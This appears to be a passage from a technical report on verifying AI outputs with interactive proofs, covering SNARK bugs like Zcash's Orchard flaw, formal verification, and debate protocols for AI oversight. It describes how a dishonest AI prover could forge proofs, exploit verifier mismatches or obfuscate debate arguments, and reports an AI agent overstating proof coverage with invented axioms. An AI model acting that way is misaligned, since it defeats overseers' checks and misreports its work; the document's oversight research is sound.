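Of the 99 circuit errors, 95 were missing constraints. The most common cause, in 34 cases, was translating ordinary program logic into equations incorrectly. In another 25, a developer had left an input unrestricted, sometimes assuming that another part of the system would restrict it. In the proof systems' own code, 16 of the 23 errors were unsafe verifiers. Chaliasos and colleagues mention a recurring mistake in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, where the code leaves something out of the hash that produces the verifier's questions.

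The survey treats errors in published schemes separately and calls them less common, though one such error can affect every implementation. Its example is Frozen Heart, a weakness in implementations of Plonk, a widely used proof system. The original papers described the protocol incompletely, and programmers who followed them wrote unsound code.

The firm can't tell from the table which layer is safest, because people find errors where they look. Auditors found 86 of the 99 circuit errors, and their clients usually want a review of their own new circuits, not of the proof system that everyone shares. Many of the reports also didn't include a working exploit. Chaliasos and colleagues found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system, but they note that secrecy features can make an attack hard to detect.

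### Two ways to counterfeit Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose users can hide who pays whom and how much. Since nobody else can see the amounts, each hidden payment comes with a SNARK showing that it creates no new money. A soundness bug lets a prover create extra coins without anyone else seeing them.

Zcash launched in 2016 with a proof system that Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza had published two years earlier. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered an error in the published scheme. In this scheme, the verifier adds the public part of a statement to the calculation, and the prover adds the private part. A tag on the prover's part is supposed to guarantee that it contains nothing public, because the prover should have tags only for private values. But the setup also published the tags for the public values. A prover with a valid proof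 about the number 5 could therefore present it as a proof about 7 by adding a tagged correction of −2 to cancel the difference. The company kept the flaw secret and switched to a different proof system in October 2018. It disclosed the flaw in February 2019 and said it had seen no evidence of counterfeiting.

The flaw that came to light in 2026 was in a circuit used by Orchard, a pool of hidden coins that opened in May 2022. To spend an Orchard coin, the owner proves that they have the coin's key and publishes a nullifier, a kind of serial number that stops them from spending the coin again. One part of the proof checks that multiplying a certain point on an elliptic curve by the key gives the address recorded in the coin. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54496*, the official US record of the flaw, no constraint required the point used in this multiplication to be the correct one. The prover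 could therefore use a different point.

With ordinary numbers in place of points, suppose the address is 12 and the real base is 4, so the right key is 3. A prover who can choose the base can claim the key is 6 and use a base of 2. This is just as easy on a curve, because anyone can divide a point by a number they know. A different key gives a different nullifier, so the prover could spend the same coin again. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

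*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, describes how the flaw was discovered. Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for vulnerabilities before attackers found them. Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May, for a targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw on 29 May. It had been there for more than four years. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins on a private test network. Zcash's developers deployed an emergency fix on 1 June and finished the wider response the next day. After the public disclosure on 4 June, the price of the coin fell by about half, according to Bloomberg.

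Cryptography alone can't establish whether anyone used the flaw during those four years, because a counterfeit payment looks like any other. Wilcox and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the flaw had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers, and few people had Hornby's combination of skill, custom software and recent AI tools. But the cryptographers' failure to find the flaw is weak evidence that attackers with a strong AI system would also have missed it. Timing is a better argument if earlier models couldn't find the flaw, since attackers would then have had only about four days with the new model before the fix.

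To find out more, Wilcox and colleagues also propose that owners move their coins from Orchard to a new pool through a "turnstile", which compares how many coins come out with how many went in. If owners had put in 100 coins and a counterfeiter had made 30 more, the turnstile would stop after 100. The total supply would be safe, but a commenter on the disclosure points out that a quick counterfeiter could move the fake coins out first. The owners of the last 30 genuine coins would then bear the loss.

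Ben-Sasson, who helped create Zcash and co-designed its flawed first proof system, told Bloomberg that "there will be more exploits" and that attackers will sometimes find the bugs first. He thinks Zcash was lucky that a friendly researcher found the bug before attackers did. The survey's 94 soundness errors in circuits make his prediction plausible. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute many circuit errors to developers who weren't used to writing programs as equations.

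### Bugs in OpenVM and CIRCL

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reports a critical soundness bug (CVE-2026-46669) in OpenVM, a zkVM. Chaliasos and Pham found the bug with zkao, an AI auditor sold by their employer, the auditing firm zkSecurity. Their report therefore also advertises zkao, but OpenVM's developers agreed that the bug was critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0.

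The bug was in a library for pairing checks, which programs use to verify some signatures and SNARKs. A pairing check multiplies several values together, raises the product to a very large power, and tests whether the result is 1. To avoid the slow exponentiation, the library lets the prover supply some helper values, including a scaling factor. This shortcut is valid only if the factor comes from a restricted set called a subfield, whose members the exponentiation would have turned into 1 anyway. The library didn't enforce this restriction, so a dishonest prover could forge any pairing check by choosing whatever factor balanced the equation, just as it can choose any remainder in the division example.

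OpenVM's proving system itself was sound. A proof about an affected program would correctly show that the program ran and that its pairing check passed, but passing the check would not show that the inputs were valid. If the firm's analysis program used this library to check a signature on the customer records, the AI system could substitute other records and still produce a valid proof.

Earlier scans had missed the bug. The firm first ran Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 on OpenVM with simple prompts and expert-written instructions, then repeated the scans with the next version of each model. The models labelled several findings critical or high, but none of these was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think the code was too interconnected for this approach, because two modules can be secure separately but insecure together. Their own tool ran for more than nine and a half hours and returned more findings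 than the researchers had time to examine in depth, but the bug stood out quickly because it came with a short working demonstration.

An earlier post, *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), describes seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from Cloudflare. General-purpose models with expert-written instructions found six of them, and zkao found the seventh. The AI systems' severity ratings matched Cloudflare's for only two of the bugs. They were higher for four and lower for one.

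Two of the seven were errors in how the code checked proofs that two numbers hide the same secret exponent. In one, the code let the prover choose the security parameter, which determines how hard the verifier's random question is to guess. A prover who could reduce the question to a single bit would guess it half the time. In the other, the code hashed a number and its negative as the same bytes, so the hash didn't distinguish between them. Cloudflare rated both errors as low severity, but either could be enough to stop the soundness theorem from applying to its verifier.

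### AI systems that check security proofs

An AI system that suspects a bug in code can write an exploit and run it. A suspected gap in a security proof offers no such test, because somebody has to judge whether the reasoning about assumptions and probabilities actually fails. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, present a system called A0 that tries to turn this judgement into a training signal. It relies on three documents, called books:

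1. an audit playbook that guides the search for flaws;
2. an answerbook that lists the reference flaws in each test case;
3. a grading playbook that sets out how much credit a reported flaw deserves.

When A0 reports something the books don't cover, human experts decide the case and revise the books. The system's standard of correctness is therefore whatever the experts have written down so far. A0 is useful for finding more flaws of the kinds experts recognise, but its finding no flaws is much weaker evidence of correctness than a machine-checked proof.

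Another approach is to look for a concrete counterexample to a paper's claims. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks, most of them wrong, and discard those that failed exact tests before a researcher assessed the rest. Eight published constructions failed at their designers' stated parameters or did not meet their stated claims. One was a lattice-based commitment scheme in which a commitment can be opened to any message. With such a scheme, Peggy could meet all of Vic's demands in the protocol of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau without knowing any satisfying values.

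Olejnik and Naskrecki conclude that every failure lay "one level above the assumption" behind the construction. The designers had incorrectly used hard problems that were still as hard as before. The false lemma that Fluri and colleagues exposed in KINDI's security proof was the same kind of error.

Papers on succinct arguments contain errors too. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, reports that Google's Gemini, acting as an adversarial reviewer, found a bug that people had missed in a paper on short non-interactive arguments by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company, which builds proof systems, used Claude to translate its own protocols into Lean. In 30 pages of dense mathematics, this uncovered an error in the company's claim that one protocol hid the witness perfectly, when it did so only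 statistically. The error concerned secrecy, so it didn't help a dishonest prover, but a soundness error could get past human readers in the same way.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can also use these AI systems, and they have some advantages. They can scan a verifier before anyone relies on it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Hornby's discovery went well because somebody had paid him to look and the developers could act within days.

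A dishonest prover has an advantage over a defender because it can automatically discard suspected bugs that it can't exploit. It can try a thousand of them on its own copy of the verifier and keep whichever one gets a false statement accepted. A defender can run the same test, but also has to worry about suspected bugs that nobody has managed to exploit yet, and zkSecurity's researchers couldn't examine all of their tool's findings in depth. A clean scan is also weak evidence that code is safe. Four models had scanned OpenVM without finding anything exploitable before zkSecurity's tool found the critical bug.

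Chaliasos and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which a system accepts a result only if two different proof systems agree on it. The firm might already ask for two proofs in case a hardness assumption is broken. If the circuits and verifiers were written separately, the second proof would also guard against bugs in them. If the two systems disagree, somebody has to resolve the disagreement before the firm can use the result. Two proofs wouldn't help if the program in each called the same faulty library.

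### What a machine-checked proof of a verifier establishes

A stronger response is to prove that the verifier is correct. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest that this may be feasible because a verifier's scope is limited. The prover is usually the largest and most heavily optimised part of the system, but soundness doesn't depend on it. Only the protocol, the circuit and the verifier need a proof, and a complete one has three parts:

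1. For the protocol, it shows that any prover that gets a false statement accepted with more than a stated probability can be turned into an attack on a named assumption.
2. For the circuit, it shows that every solution of the equations corresponds to a correct run of the program.
3. For the code, it shows that the running verifier accepts only what the mathematical verifier accepts.

In the division example, the theorem would be that any q and r that satisfy the circuit's constraints are the true quotient and remainder. Without the limit on r, this theorem could not be proved, because q = 2 and r = 7 would be a counterexample. Unlike a test, the theorem covers every value a dishonest prover could supply.

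Such a proof still assumes that the underlying problems are hard and that a real hash function can stand in for a random oracle. It also depends on the verifier's formal specification matching its intended meaning. If the person who states the circuit theorem forgets to require that r be less than 5, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker theorem and the bug will survive.

Verified cryptographic code has had problems of this kind. Symbolic Software (2026), one side of a public dispute, claims to have found two errors in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a verified library from the company Cryspen, and a third in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation called complete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) is more direct evidence, because it reports failures in its own project. AI agents wrote a collection of security software, and a verification tool confirmed 49,280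 proof obligations. Some defects, including an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters and a key derivation with values in the wrong order, still got through because they violated no stated requirement.

AI agents can also make the proofs look more complete than they are. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the conditions for a whole code library. A manual audit found that 11 of its "proofs" rested on axioms that the agent had invented, and all but one of those were invalid. In five other cases, a proof succeeded locally but broke proofs elsewhere. The researchers then added automatic checks to prevent common mistakes of this sort. Such checks can detect an unapproved axiom fairly easily, but they can't distinguish a specification that leaves out a requirement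 from a good one.

The checking tools can also fail. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The firm found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a function for cutting up strings, not in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each logical step.

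*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar weakness in checkers that AI agents built to validate the output of other proof tools. The checkers' formal rules failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a symbol that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false result. An AI prover trying to get past the firm's verifier could search for the same kind of mismatch.

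Projects to verify proof systems were well under way by late 2026. Shielded Labs started one for the Orchard circuit after the Orchard flaw. The Ethereum Foundation has one for zkVMs that prove Ethereum's own computations. As part of that project, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates production code from the programming language Rust into Lean, uses shared libraries of specifications to state what the code should do, and has AI systems write the proofs. Klaus and colleagues stress that Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. The firm would still have to trust the translation from Rust and the specifications.

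FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released in November 2026, goes further by including a verified verifier that anyone can run. It proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

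The release has two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, meant for daily use, is written in C++ and has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. This agreement is useful evidence, but it again comes only from samples, and a dishonest prover would look for a file on which the two disagree. The firm could avoid the problem by running the slow verifier whenever a result matters enough.

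Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the team supplies an interactive viewer to help.

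## Protocols that stay sound against an unlimited prover

Even a fully verified SNARK verifier relies on a hardness assumption. Some protocols need no such assumption because they have statistical soundness, which means that a false statement almost never passes, however much computing power the prover has. Many of them are built on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

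### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values at a huge number of points while evaluating the polynomial at only one. Let f be a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each, over a finite field of p elements. The prover claims that the values of f add up to H over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. With 40 variables, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms.

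The lecture notes MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) set out the steps:

1. The prover adds up f over all settings of every variable except the first. It sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable with degree at most d.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r₁ and sends it. The prover now has to show that f, with its first variable fixed at r₁, adds up to g₁(r₁) over the remaining variables.
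4. They repeat this for each remaining variable.
5. The verifier evaluates f at the point (r₁, …, rₙ) and accepts only if the result equals gₙ(rₙ).

For example, take f(x, y) = x + 2xy in a field of 101 elements. Its values on the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4, but the prover claims 10. The honest first polynomial is 4x, which would fail step 2, so the prover sends 10x instead. The verifier draws 5. The prover now has to defend the value 50, although the true value is 20. In the second round the honest polynomial is 5 + 10y, but the prover sends 50y, which passes because 0 + 50 = 50. The verifier draws 7. The prover's polynomial gives 350, which is 47 in this field, but f(5, 7) is 75, so the verifier rejects.

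This prover would have succeeded if the first draw had been 0, where 10x and 4x agree, or if the second had been 38, where 50y and 5 + 10y agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A false claim therefore has at most a d/p chance of becoming true in each round, and at most an nd/p chance over n rounds.

With 40 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound is 120/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹²¹. The prover sends four 16-byte coefficients in each round, or about 2.6 kilobytes over all 40 rounds.

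The bound comes only from counting points where polynomials agree, so it doesn't depend on the prover's running time. It would hold even if P = NP, and it holds against a quantum computer or an AI system that has secretly found a SHA-256 collision. The firm no longer needs the premises that limit the AI system to t steps and rule out collisions. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the same bound, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol sound in the proof checker Isabelle.

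### What the guarantee costs

The verifier has to draw each random number after it receives the polynomial for that round. If the prover in the example knew that the first draw would be 5, it could send 37 + 37x. This polynomial passes step 2, because 37 + 74 = 111, which is 10 in this field. It also has the true value 20 at x = 5, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and get the false sum accepted. Each number only has to be unpredictable until the prover has sent that round's polynomial, so the verifier can reveal it afterwards.

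The prover and verifier have to exchange messages in every round. Replacing the verifier's random draws with hash values would give the firm a proof in a single file, but an unlimited prover could then retry in private until a false proof passed.

An honest prover also cannot prove everything efficiently. In 1992, Adi Shamir used sum-check to show that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. According to MIT, however, an honest prover in his protocol needs at least 2 to the power S log S steps for a computation that uses S units of memory. If S is 100, that is about 2⁶⁶⁴ steps. Such a protocol stays sound against an unlimited cheater, but it is useless if the honest prover also needs unlimited computing power.

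Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented a practical alternative in 2008. Their GKR protocol is doubly efficient, which means that an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. It treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers, each computed from the one below:

1. The prover states the circuit's output.
2. The two sides run sum-check to turn the claim about the output into a claim about one random point of a polynomial that encodes the layer below.
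3. They repeat this for each layer until only a claim about the input remains.
4. The verifier, which has the input, checks this last claim itself.

The errors from the layers add up slowly. In the bound given by *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026), a layer that reads 2ˢ values adds at most (8s + 1)/|F| to the error, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of about a billion values each, or about a trillion values in total, the error over a field of 2¹²⁸ elements is at most about 2⁻¹¹⁰.

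The verifier's work grows with the number of layers. Adding up a billion loan repayments in pairs takes only 30 layers, so the firm's laptop would save a great deal of time. If each of a simulation's trillion steps depends on the result of the previous one, the circuit has about a trillion layers and checking saves no time. The laptop also has to read the whole input. Kilian's protocol doesn't limit the computation's shape or require the verifier to see the witness. The firm would give up both advantages to avoid the hardness assumption.

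Sum-check also relies on exact arithmetic, whereas most AI models and much statistical software round their numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) generalises it to claims that a sum is approximately H. The verifier tolerates an error δ in each round, and the chance that it accepts a false claim depends on how δ compares with the error in the prover's original claim. A large error is therefore much easier to catch than a small one. For example, a claimed repayment rate of 94 percent might be easy to reject if the true rate is 60 percent, but not if it is 93.9 percent.

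### Models trained to prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply interactive proofs to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then convinces a verifier that the answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that people specify this verifier by hand and keep it fixed, and that it must be sound against every prover. The model's ability to convince the verifier is measured only on average, over a particular distribution of questions.

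As with Tegmark's verified programs, a failed proof leaves the firm without a usable answer but doesn't make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong one. This is true even if the share of answers the model can prove falls from 90 percent to 20 on a new kind of question. An ordinary model with 90 percent accuracy lacks this protection, because the user can't tell which tenth of the answers is wrong.

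Soundness is a property of the verifier alone, but someone first has to design an interactive proof for the task. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that work on self-proving models concentrates on computations that already have such a proof. Many tasks people want AI systems to do depend on human judgement, for which no such proof is available.

### Debate between two AI systems

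Suppose the firm asks an AI system to draft a long contract and wants to know whether a lawyer would approve every clause. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but has no code to inspect. This is a problem for sum-check, because the verifier's last step evaluates f at a random point in a finite field, such as (5, 7), not just at zeros and ones. A lawyer can say whether a clause is fair, but such a point doesn't correspond to any question a lawyer could answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single-prover interactive proofs are false once a computation can consult an arbitrary black box.

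Debate gets around this by adding a second AI system that argues the opposite case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and showed that if two unlimited debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the honest debater in this model may have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real AI system can do.

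Their doubly efficient version limits the honest debater's work but still allows the dishonest one unlimited computing power. In its simplest form, one debater writes out every step of the argument, the other names a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by checking each one. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, which is about 20 million steps for a million-step argument. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to judges who don't always give the same answer, and formalised their main theorem for that case in Lean.

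Debate's soundness guarantee therefore covers a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, but its formal definition assumes the other debater is honest. If both AI systems lie, or the second fails to object, the theorem gives no guarantee. The debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately. Debate thus replaces an assumption that certain problems are hard to solve with one about another AI system's behaviour, whereas a self-proving model's verifier needs no honest ally.

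### When limits on computation help the liar

Writing out every step may be impractical if an AI system reaches its conclusion by shortcuts that people can't follow. In a recursive debate, one side splits its claim into a few subclaims, the other side picks one to challenge, and they continue until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a weakness of this method called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent knows one is false but can't find out which.

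For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Bob can't factor the number, so he has about one chance in a thousand of challenging the false one. If he challenges a true one, Alice wins the debate even though her original claim was false.

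The difficulty of factoring, which stops Peggy from cheating in the protocol of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, here stops Bob from exposing Alice. The problem doesn't appear in the original model of debate, because an unlimited Bob would factor the number. But it isn't purely theoretical, because according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob assigns each one a probability, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and Bob gives each a probability of 90 percent. If Alice picks one at random and says his figure is too low, it is 10 points too low nine times in ten and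 90 points too high the other time. On average she gains nothing, so she can't profit from a flaw that neither of them can locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. This is weaker than statistical soundness, because Bob needs more computation as Alice uses more, and the guarantee is an average over questions. The proof also builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first.

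The protocol can reject good arguments too. Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9 percent. If he treats them as independent, he gives the whole argument a probability of only about 37 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. Stability affects only whether an honest Alice can win, so an unstable argument doesn't let a false claim through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by combining many pieces of evidence, but soundness then depends on the evidence being sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

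### A single prover with human judgement

In a July 2026 paper, Chen and two colleagues ask whether debate's second AI system is necessary. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, the right incentives and at least one truthful side. Kalai, a co-author, also helped design the GKR protocol.

No single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Intuitively, if the result depends on each of 10,000 human answers, a single false answer can change it, so the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that either the computation is robust or the oracle is a low-degree polynomial.

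A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI system reports whether most of 10,000 customer complaints are justified, based on how it predicts a reviewer would judge them. If 6,000 are justified, changing 5 percent of the answers can't reverse the majority, but if only 5,001 are, changing two answers is enough to reverse it.

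Chen and colleagues present four protocols. In the table, the error is 2⁻σ, and d is the number of levels of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

| Setting | Soundness | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with independent questions | Statistical | About σ/ε | Grow with the circuit's depth |
| Robust, with d levels of questions | Statistical | About σd/ε | Grow with d times the depth |
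| Robust, with any questions | Computational | 2/ε for an error of at most one half | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | Grow with the logarithm of the input length |

The robust protocol with computational soundness is the easiest to follow:

1. The prover builds a hash tree over all its questions and answers, and sends the root.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation, with those answers, gives the claimed result.
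3. The verifier opens randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the human reviewer.
4. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches.

At ε = 0.05, this takes 40 questions. If more than 5 percent of the prover's answers are false, the chance that 40 checks miss all of them is below 13 percent. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 270 questions, still far fewer than 10,000.

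The two statistically sound protocols can't use a hash tree, because an unlimited prover could find collisions. They rely instead on an interactive proof that only has to reject lists of answers far from every valid list, which is enough if the computation is robust. If the questions are independent, the GKR protocol then checks that the questions the prover reports match those the computation generates.

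If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover also has to start by sending a checksum of each level's questions and answers, computed with an error-correcting code. Different strings can have the same checksum, but among the strings close to any given string, at most one has the right checksum. The interactive proofs keep the prover to strings within that distance, and the GKR protocol checks the questions at the first level.

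The robustness assumption allows some answers to be wrong, but the verifier's comparison in step 4 allows no mismatches. Chen and colleagues model the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. If a real reviewer gave a different answer on 2 percent of questions, an honest prover would match all 270 answers less than 1 percent of the time. The protocol would have to tolerate some mismatches to be usable with people, and the firm would then need to recalculate its soundness.

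The low-degree setting suits databases better than people, because the verifier queries a polynomial that extends the data to points outside the original table. The verifier makes only one query, but answering it takes more work than a single query suggests, because the value at a random point generally depends on every entry. Someone the verifier trusts has to compute that value. This protocol's security also depends on a lattice assumption.

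Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to run it. They have no protocol yet for a task that nobody knows how to describe as a procedure.

### What still has to be right

A protocol can be sound against an unlimited prover while the firm's use of it still depends on a hardness assumption. Suppose the firm has kept only the root of a hash tree over its customer records, and asks the AI system to prove that a record is in the tree. A path through the tree contains far more data than the root, so, as Kim explains, almost every root probably has a valid path for almost any record, including records that were never in the tree. An unlimited prover could find such a path, and the GKR protocol would correctly confirm that its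 hashes lead to the root. Kim has to assume separately that nobody can find valid paths for two different records at the same position in the tree. The firm doesn't need this assumption if it keeps the records themselves.

Missing circuit constraints, bugs in the verifier's code and predictable random numbers are as dangerous here as in a SNARK. Kim notes that a missing constraint lets the prover prove a weaker statement than intended with probability one, however large the field is. He proves that a family of circuits for hash-tree updates has the intended meaning, provided the parts that compute the hashes are correct. AI systems drafted the paper, its proofs and its code under his direction. Isabelle checks some of the results, but others, including the soundness bound for an input chosen by the prover, have only written proofs.

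These theorems are harder to apply when the judge is human. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a model in which a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most q, and so survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. If q is one half, 20 rounds reduce the error probability to about one in a million. The model requires a judge who can confirm valid answers and recognise errors before becoming too tired. It also requires the rounds to be independent, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges as an assumption in earlier work of this kind.

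In sum-check, the bound of d/p applies to each round regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, but a human judge who misunderstands an argument in the first round will probably still misunderstand it in the twentieth. If a judge has a blind spot that covers one false claim in a hundred, more rounds can't bring the error rate below 1 percent. A prover that can choose its claims could also look for the blind spot. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. *Trust but Verify* warns that such a model may miss flawed arguments or reject valid ones near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness and tests whether questioning separates reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.
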